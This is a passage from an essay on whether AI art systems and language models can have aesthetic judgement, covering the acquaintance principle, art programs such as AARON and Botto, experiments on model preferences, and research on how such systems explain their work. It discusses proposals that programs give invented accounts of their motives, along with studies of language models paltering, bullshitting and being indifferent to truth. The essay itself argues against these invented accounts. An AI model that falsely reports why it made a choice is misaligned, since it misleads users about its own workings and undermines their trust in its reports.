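An obvious objection is that critics cite ordinary features all the time, as when they say that a picture lacks balance because one group of figures is so far to the left. Sibley replied that critics mention such features to help other people see what they have seen. They also use metaphors, comparisons, repetition and gestures, or ask the viewer to imagine a patch in a lighter yellow. The viewer checks the claim by looking. A language model can help viewers in this way too, however it reached its own verdict.

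### Judging what one has not seen

Richard Wollheim's acquaintance principle, which he named in 1980, holds that judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and that people can hardly pass such judgements on to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) traces the idea to Immanuel Kant, who wrote that a hundred people praising a poem cannot make someone find it beautiful.

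If the principle is right, a language model that knows a painting only from text can report other people's judgements of it but can't make its own. Models' opinions of films seem to be largely second-hand. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that eight models tended to prefer critically acclaimed films. The tendency was stronger in larger models, and the films' public visibility did not fully explain it. The models probably picked up the preference from critics' writing.

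Poems are different because a language model receives the poem itself, though as pieces of text rather than sound. A vision model likewise receives the picture. The acquaintance principle doesn't settle whether receiving a work amounts to experiencing it, which is much the same dispute as the one over Searle's Chinese room.

The principle also has critics. A good photograph often seems enough for judging a painting, and *On an apparent truism in aesthetics* (2003) discusses the challenge that people can also base adequate judgements on descriptions. Some philosophers think people can judge certain works of conceptual art without seeing them. Sauchelli, in *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics*, argues that such works don't refute the principle. Nanay, in *Acquaintance Principle, imagination, and mental imagery*, asks why anyone should read film critics if nothing they say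 can justify a reader's own judgement of a film.

*Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) offers some evidence that a written description can convey much of what people like in a picture. The study ranked text-only models by their written ideas for pictures, and people then compared images made from those ideas without seeing the text. In 142 of the 147 pairs with a clear favourite, people preferred the image from the higher-ranked model. These images followed the text faithfully, so the result provides little evidence about judging a picture that differs from its description.

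Philosophers who defend aesthetic testimony say that a person may reasonably believe a film is moving because a reliable friend said so. They agree that the friend's word can't supply the experience of being moved. It also leaves the person with little to say about what makes the film moving, except what the friend said. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Robert Hopkins's requirement that people grasp the grounds for an aesthetic belief to have a right to it. Even if that is too strict for beliefs, it is sensible for explanations. A text-only model might reasonably believe that a painting is beautiful, but if it explained this with "I love how the light falls on the wall", it would be giving someone else's reason.

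### Filters and foundations

A program can take its own pictures as input and still evaluate them by a standard that played no part in making them. In *Theory as Architecture*, a 2026 paper on AI art systems, Sims therefore distinguishes two roles for aesthetic theory. Applied theory filters finished work. A generator makes pictures, a separate measure selects some of them, and changing the measure doesn't change the generator. Constitutive theory is built into how the system works and determines what the system measures, aims for and treats as success.

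Sims's test is to imagine replacing the theory with another and to ask whether the system's categories of judgement would change, or only its scores. The difference is like that between putting a new colour filter on a telescope, which alters the picture of the same sky, and switching to a radio telescope, which detects different things. In 1933 the mathematician George Birkhoff proposed that aesthetic value is order divided by complexity, M = O/C. A system built on this formula would give a score of 2 both to a picture with order 6 and complexity 3 and to one with order 12 and complexity 6, and it couldn't distinguish their value in any other way. A system built on Anjan Chatterjee's theory would assess sensation, emotion and meaning separately. It could find that a picture engages the senses but means little, which no adjustment to Birkhoff's formula would allow.

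Sims applied the test to five systems and also assessed whether their standards form a coherent theory and whether the systems can revise them:

| System | What guides its choices | Are the standards built in? | Are they coherent? | Can the system revise them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AARON | About 300 rules written by Harold Cohen | Strongly | Implicitly | No |
| The Painting Fool | Measures that it generates itself | Partly | No explicit theory | Partly |
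| AICAN | Closeness to past art and ambiguity of style | Strongly, but narrowly | Strongly, but narrowly | No |
| Botto | Self-criticism and community votes | Partly, but votes act as a filter | Unclear | Only through outside feedback |
| Keke Terminal | Automatic ratings and social media engagement | Weakly | No | Only through outside feedback |

From 1968 until 2016, Harold Cohen developed AARON, a program that draws and paints. His rules about posture, space and composition shaped each picture as the program made it, and different rules would have made different features relevant. The Painting Fool can invent new measures, and since 2015 it has been able to analyse a painting while working on it. It can discover that pencil drawings tend to look bleak, but it has no account of why that matters in a picture.

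AICAN, a neural network from 2017, generates images meant to resemble art without belonging to a recognisable style. This aim comes from the psychologist Colin Martindale's theory of how art changes over time. AICAN passes the test because a different theory would have required a different aim and design. But Martindale's theory is about populations of styles, so AICAN can't evaluate whether a particular picture is well composed.

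Botto, which began in 2021, critiques its own drafts on composition, lighting, narrative, audience appeal and meme potential. An online community then votes on its pictures, and the votes train a model that pre-selects later ones. Keke Terminal, from 2024, learns to predict which pictures people will like. If its engineers swapped one audience for another, it would still be predicting approval. Sims concludes that both systems decide for themselves what to make but depend on people for what counts as good.

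The test helps distinguish judgement from prediction, since a system that only predicts approval has no standard by which it could disagree with its audience. The demand for a theory of aesthetic value is less convincing, because many good illustrators have none and think about lighting, story and audience all at once, much as Botto does. Sims also accepts that a system built on a crude theory may make worse art than one with a filter.

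The demand means that a language model with a subtle sense of composition from its training could, oddly, do worse on the test than one confined to a few numbers. Sims counts asking a model to assess a picture's balance as applied theory, because the model uses categories it already had. Giving the model measurements chosen according to a theory, and restricting it to reasoning about those, brings it closer to constitutive theory.

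### Whose reasons AARON had

Sims writes that AARON had aesthetic reasons for its choices, traceable to Cohen's artistic commitments. This could mean that there were reasons behind the choices or that the program itself had them. Suppose one rule put a plant beside any leaning figure because Cohen thought leaning figures looked unsupported. Cohen would have had a reason for the rule, but AARON would only have applied it, as a website applies a rule against short passwords.

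In 2006 Cohen reported that a simple procedure for choosing colours did as well as the rules he had built up over twenty years. Sims points out that AARON could never have discovered this or responded to it. Cohen could change his commitments because of what he saw, but AARON's rules changed only when he rewrote them, so the reasons are better described as Cohen's.

But Cohen's reasons don't fully explain the pictures either, because AARON made many choices that he had not foreseen. If Sibley is right, a rule that suits leaning figures in general can't guarantee that this plant improves this picture, so someone has to look. Before Cohen looked, the answer to "Why is the plant there?" would have been that he thought such figures needed support, but nobody had yet judged whether this one did.

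### Preferences that nobody chose

Michael Cook and Simon Colton tried in 2015 to give software preferences of its own. They wanted to avoid both copying a person's opinions and making a random choice each time. Their system generates short pieces of code that compare two items and return a preference for one of them, or for neither. It starts with random code, then combines and alters the pieces over several generations, selecting them by this score:

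score = 0.5 × order-independence + 0.25 × decisiveness + 0.25 × consistency

Order-independence is the share of pairs in which the code chooses the same item when the two are swapped. Decisiveness is the share of pairs in which it chooses one of the items at all. Consistency is the share of triples without a contradiction, such as preferring A to B and B to C but not A to C. A piece of code with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 1 would score 0.45 + 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.9. The formula doesn't favour any particular kind of item. One piece of code ranked monsters in a simple game by health, and Cook and Colton described another as preferring redder colours.

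The printed code for the colours doesn't fit that description. It checks whether the square of the second colour's red value is greater than the first colour's red value. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, this is true whenever the second value is at least 16. With red values of 100 and 200, the code gives the same result in either order, so its choice depends on position. If the program had output "I prefer redder colours" as its explanation, that explanation would have been wrong about the code.

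If the monster code output "I chose this one because it is healthier", that explanation would be faithful and, unlike the news poet's "I like", would predict the next choice. Cook and Colton conceded that their software's preferences are in some ways equivalent to random choice. They valued these preferences mainly because observers can question them, which may make the software seem more creative.

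A preference can be real even if its origin is arbitrary. Few people who like green can say why. But taste requires more than a stable preference. A painter who loves red can see when it is ruining her picture, while code that always ranks the redder colour higher has no way to detect that a picture has too much red. Such code can support the statement "I prefer this one", if "prefer" only describes a pattern of choices, but not "this one is better because of the red".

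### Experiments on machine taste

Language models also have preferences that nobody deliberately gave them. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of first names, invented city names and numbers. They worded the question in 50 ways and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 20,000 comparisons for each kind of item. All the models tended to prefer larger numbers, choosing them between 70% and 79% of the time. They also tended to prefer names popular among babies born in 2020, and most favoured names that begin with a vowel.

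These regularities are less stable than they look. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever name came first 82% of the time. Wording also affected every preference whose variation Blumer and colleagues tested. When asked which item it "would put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always gave the alphabetically first one. That is a reasonable reading of the question, but many other rewordings shifted the choices for no obvious reason. The study used mostly smaller, cheaper models, so the strongest models may be more consistent.

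A model's internal representation of a picture may be more stable than what it writes about the picture. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026) used probes to read aesthetic attributes of photographs from a small model's internal activity. The probes worked about equally well whether the model was told to assess the picture or describe the weather. They detected the information, but they can't show that the model would use it to judge a picture.

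How well a model agrees with people depends on what it is judging. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a vision model's ratings of generated images correlated with human ratings at 0.57 to 0.70, roughly as well as people's ratings matched one another's. But the model was too lenient about flaws that people consistently noticed, such as unreadable text and misaligned layouts.

High agreement can also come from a badly built test. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, examined 250 pairs of designs that three experts had judged. Always choosing the first design would score 95.6%, because the experts' favourite was usually in that position. A rule that looked only for telltale words in the filenames would score 91.2%. After the researchers randomised the positions, all five models still scored 100% on books, brands and technical designs. The experts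 had been unanimous on those pairs, so the pairs were probably too easy. On posters, photographs and other visual work, the models scored between about 84% and 91%.

Models also agree with one another, sometimes more than people do. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Machine Taste*, had models rank songs and silent music videos by 14 K-pop groups, then measured agreement on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. For videos, the 28 model configurations scored between 0.47 and 0.77, depending on the group. For songs, six configurations scored between 0.14 and 0.43, and six random rankings would average about 0.17. The models' favourite videos tended to have more YouTube views, but the strength of the link varied by group.

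Such agreement might reflect a shared sensitivity to good videos or just similar training. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) gives a reason for caution, though it studies the cultural values that images express and not their beauty. Its model judges shared a standard that differed from the human one. They agreed with each other in 74% of cases, while human annotators agreed with each other in only 54%. Most people saw no real difference between the two images in 30 of 60 pairs, while most models saw none in only 5.

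The standard a model applies can also differ from the one it was given. *Lost in Read-out* (2026) tested five vision-language models on judging the quality of photographs. In one large collection, people's ratings rose with sharpness (a correlation of 0.60) and were almost unrelated to colourfulness (−0.02). The models gave more weight to colour and less to sharpness than people did. Probes of their internal activity showed less of this bias. The models' answers about quality partly reflected how appealing the photograph looked.

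If such a model said it rated a photograph highly for its sharpness, it might be wrong about what raised the rating. None of these experiments measured how well a model's stated standards predicted its later choices.

### Testing a stated standard

Suppose a language model writes that it prefers plain endings in poems because ornate ones weaken the feeling. Researchers record this statement before the model makes any choices, so that it can't adjust its standard to fit them. They then write two endings for each poem. A poem about a dead father's coat might end with "The coat still hangs there" or with "The coat hangs there, a cathedral of wool". They leave out authors' names, show each pair in both orders and word the question about which ending is better in several ways. If the choices change with the order or the wording, they don't show a stable preference, and the test ends there.

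Plain endings are usually shorter, so the model might really prefer short ones. To separate the two, the researchers write 100 pairs in which the plain ending is shorter in 50 and longer in the other 50. Here are two possible results:

| Model | Plain ending chosen when shorter | Plain ending chosen when longer | Plain endings chosen in all | Shorter endings chosen in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 87 of 100 | 53 of 100 |
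| B | 45 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 53 of 100 | 87 of 100 |

If the researchers had used only the first 50 pairs, both models would have appeared to prefer plain endings equally. Model A's choices fit its stated standard, while Model B is choosing by length. The researchers should test other possible explanations in the same way, such as a preference for common words. They should also ask human readers which endings are better. If the plain endings in the test are better written, any competent judge would choose them, and the result would be little evidence of Model A's own standards.

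The researchers next test whether the standard guides the model's own writing. In a new conversation that doesn't mention plainness, they ask the model to write ten poems and revise them. If it keeps adding ornate images like "cathedrals of wool", its preference for plainness as a reader doesn't guide its writing, and "I ended it there because I wanted it plain" would be a poor explanation of its poems.

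The last step is to look for exceptions, since Sibley's argument implies that plainness can't improve every poem. The researchers include a comic poem with a pompous speaker, where a plain ending falls flat. A model that applies a rule will still choose the plain ending, but one that judges the poem should choose the ornate ending and be able to explain that pomposity suits this speaker. The researchers then test this reason, because a model could excuse any choice by inventing an exception. They rewrite the poem with a modest speaker, keep both endings and ask again. If the speaker's pomposity was the reason for the choice, the model should now prefer the plain ending.

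## Describing an aesthetic the system does not have

A language model that picks endings by their length could still tell readers that it wanted a plain ending. Some researchers in computational creativity would accept that explanation. Charnley and colleagues proposed in 2012 that programs should explain their own work. They called these explanations framing and held that framing "need not be factually accurate". Artists forget how they made things, stay vague on purpose and sometimes falsify the story, so Charnley and colleagues saw no need for software to keep to the facts.

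### An oak tree in a glass of water

Their main example was *An Oak Tree*, a glass of water that Michael Craig-Martin displayed with a text insisting that it is an oak. He wrote the text as an interview with himself. When the interviewer suggests that he has simply called the glass an oak tree, he replies "Absolutely not". He adds that changing it took no effort, but that he had worked for years before he realised he could do it.

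If an invented account can supply most of a work's value, inventing one is a creative act. Charnley and colleagues therefore proposed pairing an art program with an automated story generator, which would write an account of how and why the program made each picture while the picture was being made. The generator could start from a factual record and keep as much of it as suited the story. The account might describe every step or consist of a single word with no obvious connection to the picture. It could also attribute a religious belief to the art program. A capable enough program might decide for itself how much to invent.

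*An Oak Tree* is a weaker precedent for this than it looks. Anyone in the gallery can see the glass of water, so the text is unlikely to leave visitors with false beliefs about trees. A program's statement that blue moves it is about the program itself, and visitors have no way to check it. Craig-Martin also did intend to present the glass as a work of art, which makes his case different from that of a program that invents its intention.

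As part of their proposal, Charnley and colleagues suggested that the story could feed back into the making of the work, which would make an invented motive less false. Suppose a story generator gives a painting program a fictional devotion to the sea, and the program then picks colours by how well they suit the sea. "I chose blue because I am devoted to the sea" would still be an exaggeration, but the devotion would have influenced the colour. If the program painted first and added the devotion afterwards, the devotion would have had no effect on the picture.

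### What framing is for

In 2019 Michael Cook, Simon Colton and two colleagues widened the definition of framing. They applied the term to anything that software creates, alone or with a person, in order to change how people perceive a creative work or its creator. They then distinguished five purposes:

| Purpose | What the framing does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Adds background that helps people reassess the work | The news poet names the article behind its poem |
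| Reassurance | Confirms that the system intended something | ANGELINA, a program that designs games, explains how it selected the music |
| Uncertainty and deception | Makes the work harder to interpret, or describes processes and motives that don't exist | The Painting Fool reports a positive mood but not its cause |
| Mitigation of criticism | Admits faults before anyone else points them out | The Painting Fool compares a finished portrait with the image it was aiming for |
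| Advocacy and argumentation | Defends a choice in a discussion | None known, but a program might defend a swimsuit fabric by comparing it to shark skin |

This definition depends on an explanation's intended effect, not on whether it is true. Many of ANGELINA's users couldn't tell whether it had chosen its music deliberately or at random. Its explanation gave them good reason to feel reassured, because the program had analysed the words and mood of its source text and searched a tagged music library. A program that picked music at random could print the same explanation and reassure people just as well, and both explanations would count as framing.

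Cook and colleagues knew of no creative system with deceptive framing built in, although they considered it deceptive to describe a neural network's output as "dreaming". They also knew of no research on how people's views of an AI system change when they learn that its makers misled them. Framing of any kind was rare at the time. Of 68 creative systems presented at the field's main conference between 2015 and 2018, only 12 framed their work, none of them from 2017. That has changed with language models, which will write an artist's statement on request.

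### Lying, pretending and playing along

Suppose a painter makes a hillside blue because she has run out of green. A visitor asks why it is blue, and she replies, "I chose blue because it moves me." This explanation is untrue, but whether it is a lie depends on what she and the visitor know.

She may have forgotten about the green paint and believe what she says, just as the shoppers believed their explanations for choosing the stockings. If she remembers and wants to mislead the visitor, she is lying. Or she may never have asked herself whether blue moves her, and say that it does only because visitors like such remarks. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this bullshit, meaning speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he explains that bullshit need not be false, so the painter's remark could be bullshit even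 if blue does move her. He adds that the bullshitter need not intend to deceive anyone about the facts, but does conceal what he is up to.

She might also say the sentence at a party while imitating a pompous rival. Her friends know she is playing a role, so they don't take the opinion to be hers. Or she might give her children a mock museum tour in which every colour has a tragic history. They all know it is a game, and within the game the sentence counts as true.

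| Label | What the speaker knows or believes | What the audience knows |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | She believes the sentence, wrongly | They take it as a report |
| Lie | She believes it is false and wants them to believe it | They don't know that she thinks it false |
| Bullshit | She doesn't care whether it is true | They don't know that she doesn't care |
| Pretence | She knows it isn't so but acts as if it were | They may or may not know |
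| Role play | She knows the words belong to a character | They know that she is playing one |
| Shared make-believe | She knows it is true only in the game | They know this too, and join in |

All these labels assume a speaker that has beliefs, or at least one that could care about the truth. The news poet of 2012 couldn't lie about liking the sound of "attack" and "snake", because it had no beliefs about what it liked. The people who wrote its templates could have used it to lie, as an advertiser can use a poster. A language model could lie about being moved by blue only if it had a state that worked like the belief "blue does not move me" and produced the sentence to make someone think otherwise.

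Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed in 2023 that role play is a good way to describe what chatbots do without assuming that they have human beliefs and desires. A model has learned from text by many kinds of people, and it continues a conversation as a suitable character would. Unlike an actor, it need not know that it is playing anyone. Their example is twenty questions, in which a person settles on an object at the start. A model may say it has thought of one, but it may reveal a different object each time the final turn is rerun, and each may fit all its earlier answers.

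One way to test a model's explanation of a finished painting is to ask it repeatedly, from the same point in the conversation, why the hillside is blue. If it answers that blue moves it, then that blue suits the season, then that it wanted to honour Picasso, it is producing things an artist might say rather than reporting a settled reason. Getting the same answer every time would be weaker evidence for a settled reason than varied answers are against one, because a fictional character can be consistent too.

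Role play makes the sentence harmless only if the audience knows it is role play. Colton doesn't consider language models "reliable witnesses" to their own creative processes, and calls a chatbot "pseudo-relatable" when users can pretend it is a person and take inspiration from its fictional account of how it works. That description doesn't fit users who think the account is accurate, because they aren't pretending.

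### The debate over "ChatGPT is bullshit"

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, argued that "bullshit", in Frankfurt's sense, is the most accurate and useful description of the false things that chatbots output. They distinguished soft bullshit, which only requires a lack of concern for truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an attempt to deceive people about what the speaker is doing. "It moves me" is soft bullshit if a model would produce it whether or not anything had moved it. It is hard bullshit only if someone also intended to deceive, perhaps the model or a company that trained it to sound like an artist.

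*The Polite Liar* (2025) traces the indifference to a common training method, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. On this account, the ratings reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, and nothing in the process rewards truth. This is too strong in general, since people usually rate an answer lower when they notice a mistake. But a rater can't check whether blue moved a model and can only judge whether the sentence sounds good, so the argument is most convincing for statements about inner states.

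*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some experimental support. It introduces a Bullshit Index to measure how indifferent language models are to truth, and finds that models trained on human feedback are more indifferent. Their paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, is also more frequent and more harmful. An art program could palter by explaining its choice of blue with "Blue has moved painters for centuries". The statement is true, but many readers would conclude that blue had moved the program.

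Frankfurt's idea doesn't suit everything a chatbot outputs. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) points out that people don't expect apologies to track the truth as assertions do, so it makes little sense to criticise an apology for indifference to truth. Something similar may hold for "How moving!", which expresses admiration more than it reports a fact. But the word "because" in "I chose blue because it moves me" makes the sentence a claim about why the hillside is blue.

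In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge objects to blanket moral judgements and wants concepts for specific kinds of bad output. That is good advice for artists' statements. A model might correctly explain that blue makes a hillside look further away, then claim to be moved by the colour. Calling both sentences bullshit would hide that a painter could learn from the first.

### Whether audiences mind

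The best argument for invented reasons is that people already accept them from artists. *Creativity Reconsidered* cites philosophers who hold that most artists are not usually pursuing conscious intentions while being creative. If they are right, many artists' statements describe intentions the artist worked out afterwards, and visitors seem to enjoy the statements anyway.

*Issues of Authenticity in Autonomously Creative Systems* (Colton, Pease and Saunders, 2018) includes several bolder examples from literature. Daniel Defoe published *Robinson Crusoe* as the true story of a castaway, "Written by himself". Joseph Addison called Defoe "a false, shuffling, prevaricating rascal", but the pretence doesn't seem to have hurt the book's popularity.

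Readers were less forgiving of James Frey, whose memoir of drug addiction, *A Million Little Pieces*, sold over five million copies. In 2006 a website reported that many of the events had never happened. Readers filed more than ten class action lawsuits, some seeking compensation for wasted time, and the publisher offered refunds. Mark Haddon avoided this with *The Curious Incident of the Dog in the Night-Time*. Its narrator is a fifteen-year-old mathematician with behavioural difficulties, and Haddon never claimed to be like him. Colton and colleagues call Frey's kind of writing inauthentic and Haddon's "non-authentic", meaning that it makes no claim to authenticity.

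These cases suggest that readers mind being misled more than they mind fiction, and that the subject of the fiction matters. Frey's readers thought they were learning how a real person had survived addiction, much as someone who asks why a hillside is blue expects to learn something about how the picture came to be that way.

### The poem about childbirth

Colton and colleagues think software faces a further problem even if nobody lies. People value a work partly because they believe it expresses its maker's experience and values, and software has not experienced love or childbirth. Colton has demonstrated this at more than a dozen talks with a short poem that mentions joy, pain, tears and fears and includes the phrases "My boy" and "Born of me, for me".

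Colton introduces the poem as the work of Maureen Q. Smith, and the audience discusses what she meant. The pain and tears are probably literal, and the fears may be about the birth or about the world the child will grow up in. Colton then says he made a mistake and the poet was a man, Maurice Q. Smith. The pain now seems to be a father's worry. Next he says Smith was a convicted child molester and the poem is about grooming a child, which makes "Born of me, for me" sinister. Then he says a computer program generated the poem from texts about childbirth. The audience can't find anything the program might have meant by "tears". Finally, Colton admits he wrote the poem himself for the demonstration.

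Audiences tend to agree that they saw more value in the poem when they believed a person had written it. Everyone hears the stories in the same order, from a speaker who suggests how to interpret them, so the demonstration isn't an experiment. But the words of the poem never change, so the differences in meaning must come from what people believe about the author. All those beliefs were false, including the last one about the program, so readers can find a meaning moving and still be wrong about whose it is.

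This also shows how much an invented artist's statement could affect viewers, because a sentence about being moved by blue gives them someone to sympathise with, as the name Maureen did. Its defenders would get no help from Roland Barthes, who argued in "The Death of the Author" that readers should set the author's intentions aside. Viewers who followed his advice would have no use for the statement, whether it was true or invented.

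### Credit for absent judgement

*Beyond ethics and aesthetics* (2026) argues that viewers assume by default that someone deliberately chose a picture's brushstrokes and composition. Knowing that a machine made the picture disrupts this assumption. In one study the paper discusses, people were about as willing to call a painting art when a robot made it as when a human did, but much less willing to call the robot an artist.

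*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, 2026) analysed a public test in which 11,123 people judged whether a person had made each of 50 unlabelled pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and named a favourite. People tended to think that a person had made their favourite, and the tendency was about as strong when AI had made it. Even among those most hostile to AI art, at least a third chose an AI-generated favourite that they believed a person had made. These results can't establish whether liking a picture led people to think a person had made it or the reverse. But many viewers credited a person's judgement for pictures that AI had made, and a first-person commentary would probably make that mistake more common.

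Viewers are more sceptical of art they believe AI made. In *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence* (2025), people who believed a set of artworks came from AI gave them an average impression score of 4.47, compared with 5.12 from those who believed people had made them. The first group also found the works less sincere and less moving. In *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works*, Petrova (2026) reports experiments in which people felt less empathy when they believed the artist was a machine. Such viewers might see a program's claim that blue moves it as further evidence of insincerity.

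Programs may not need to claim an aesthetic to be called creative. *Creativity Reconsidered* points out that a significant number of experts call AI creative while explicitly denying that it has conscious intentions. It is unclear to what extent other people imagine a conscious agent when they call AI creative.

### Whether better framing helps

Charnley and colleagues expected framing to make computer-generated work more appealing. In 2019 Leonid Berov of the University of Osnabrück tested the related assumption that better framing makes a program seem more creative. Berov had 36 people read the fairy tale "The Little Red Hen", whose plot a storytelling program could recreate. They read it with three short explanations, one at a time and in varying order, each beginning "I wanted to write a story".

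A neural network trained to summarise news wrote one explanation, in which the hen puts the bread in the oven after it is done. A person wrote another. The storytelling program produced the last from its own record of the plot, and described the story's structure, in which the other animals refuse the hen's request for help and she retaliates. For each explanation, participants rated its quality as a summary, its quality as framing and the program's creativity on scales from 1 to 5.

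| Who or what wrote the explanation | Quality as a summary | Quality as framing | Program's creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| News-trained network | 1.79 | 1.69 | 3.00 |
| Person | 3.74 | 2.49 | 3.14 |
| Storytelling program | 3.86 | 3.22 | 3.18 |

The best framing scored 1.53 points higher than the worst, but the program's creativity score rose by only 0.18 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Berov suggested that the program's explanation worked better as framing than the person's because most readers don't think about a story in terms of its structure, so the explanation gave them a new way of seeing it.

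The experiment had no condition without an explanation, so it can't show whether some framing is better than none. With 36 participants, it could also have missed a small effect. The three explanations differed in how well they described the story, but Berov had added "I wanted to write a story" to all of them, so claiming a wish might still make a program seem more creative.

*Where does the bias begin?* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments, which tested explanations that make no such claim. The researchers showed people AI-generated paintings and labelled half of them as human work. In one experiment, 65 people rated how much they liked each painting from 1 to 7. The same paintings averaged 4.87 with an AI label and 5.29 with a human label.

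In another experiment, some participants saw each painting for half a second while remembering a four-digit number, and the difference between the labels was 0.11. Others looked for at least five seconds and were told to consider the work's intended meaning, and the difference was 0.45. Wang and colleagues concluded that the bias comes mainly from thinking about a picture rather than seeing it. But the instructions may have contributed, since they told people to look for an intention in a work they believed a machine had made.

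In the third experiment, 67 people read a description of about 30 words with each painting, while another 60 saw only the paintings and their labels. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, and the researchers edited them to remove any mention of a maker or an intention. One described a figure alone in a snowy forest and suggested that the colours might evoke stillness or longing. People who saw no descriptions liked paintings labelled as human-made 0.40 points more than those labelled as AI-made, compared with 0.12 points more among people who read them.

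| Label on the painting | Liking without a description | Liking with a description |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 4.77 | 5.29 |
| Human-created | 5.17 | 5.41 |

The descriptions made people more interested in the paintings but had no clear effect on how pleasant they found them. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* (2025) lists as open questions whether people would value AI art more if they saw how a system made it or knew how much time and effort it took. *Artistic-Value Descriptions Are Associated with Higher Aesthetic Ratings than Social-Value Descriptions* (2026) found that people rated AI-generated variants of classical paintings more highly when the text was about artistic value than when it was about social value.

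Wang and colleagues' result weakens the practical case for invented feelings, because a few sentences about the picture itself removed 70% of the disadvantage of an AI label without attributing a motive to anyone. Nobody seems to have compared such descriptions with first-person statements by an AI artist. Researchers could show participants the same paintings with a neutral description, an invented feeling or an accurate note on how the program chose its colours. If they then revealed which statements were invented and asked for new ratings, they would also answer the question Cook and colleagues raised about deception.

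### Speaking from experience

Colton, Pease and Saunders suggested several ways for a program to avoid being called inauthentic. It could admit that it has no relevant experience and invite people to read its love song as if a teenage boy had written it, which would turn the song into shared make-believe. It could write science fiction, where readers may expect less first-hand knowledge. Or it could work in fields where only the product matters, since nobody would object that the inventor of a cancer drug had never lost a relative to the disease.

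Most ambitiously, they suggested that software should draw on what has actually happened to it. By 2018 The Painting Fool had painted portraits of around 1,000 people in several countries, making some of them laugh and disappointing others. If it recorded such events, it could refer to them in later work without making anything up.

In *On the Machine Condition and its Creative Expression*, Colton, Pease and colleagues (2020) developed this into a general scheme. A system would record changes to its code, hardware, data and surroundings, and its interactions with people and other software, and use these records as material for art. They imagine a program that makes pictures on a laptop in a public place until someone spills coffee on it. When the program next runs, it is on a desktop computer and its code is slightly different. It could make a picture about this and explain the picture in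 an accompanying text.

They limited the scheme to events and left out thoughts and feelings, because it is controversial whether machines have any. They also warned against translating machine events into human ones. Deleting a program's code, for instance, is not much like a person's death, and the comparison might confuse people about both.

However, a record of events would not be enough to explain a choice. Even if the coffee really was spilled, that may have had nothing to do with why the next picture was blue. Suppose The Painting Fool had recorded how long sitters looked at their portraits and used these records to choose its colours. It could then truthfully say, "I chose blue because people looked longer at the blue ones". This would be much less touching than "because it moves me", but anyone with access to the program could check the records, then alter them to see whether the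 colour changed.

Colton's recent work includes Art Done Quick, a modest app for making decorative pictures, which could give explanations of this sort. Colton had it try 612 edits on each of 100 pictures, while a neural network scored how well the results matched 500 words such as "fiery" and "ghostly". The app can now show a user a series of edits that makes a picture look more fiery, and it selected those edits because they raised the score for "fiery" in these trials. But it can't explain why the network gives the result a high score for "fiery", and Colton doesn't have it make up a reason.
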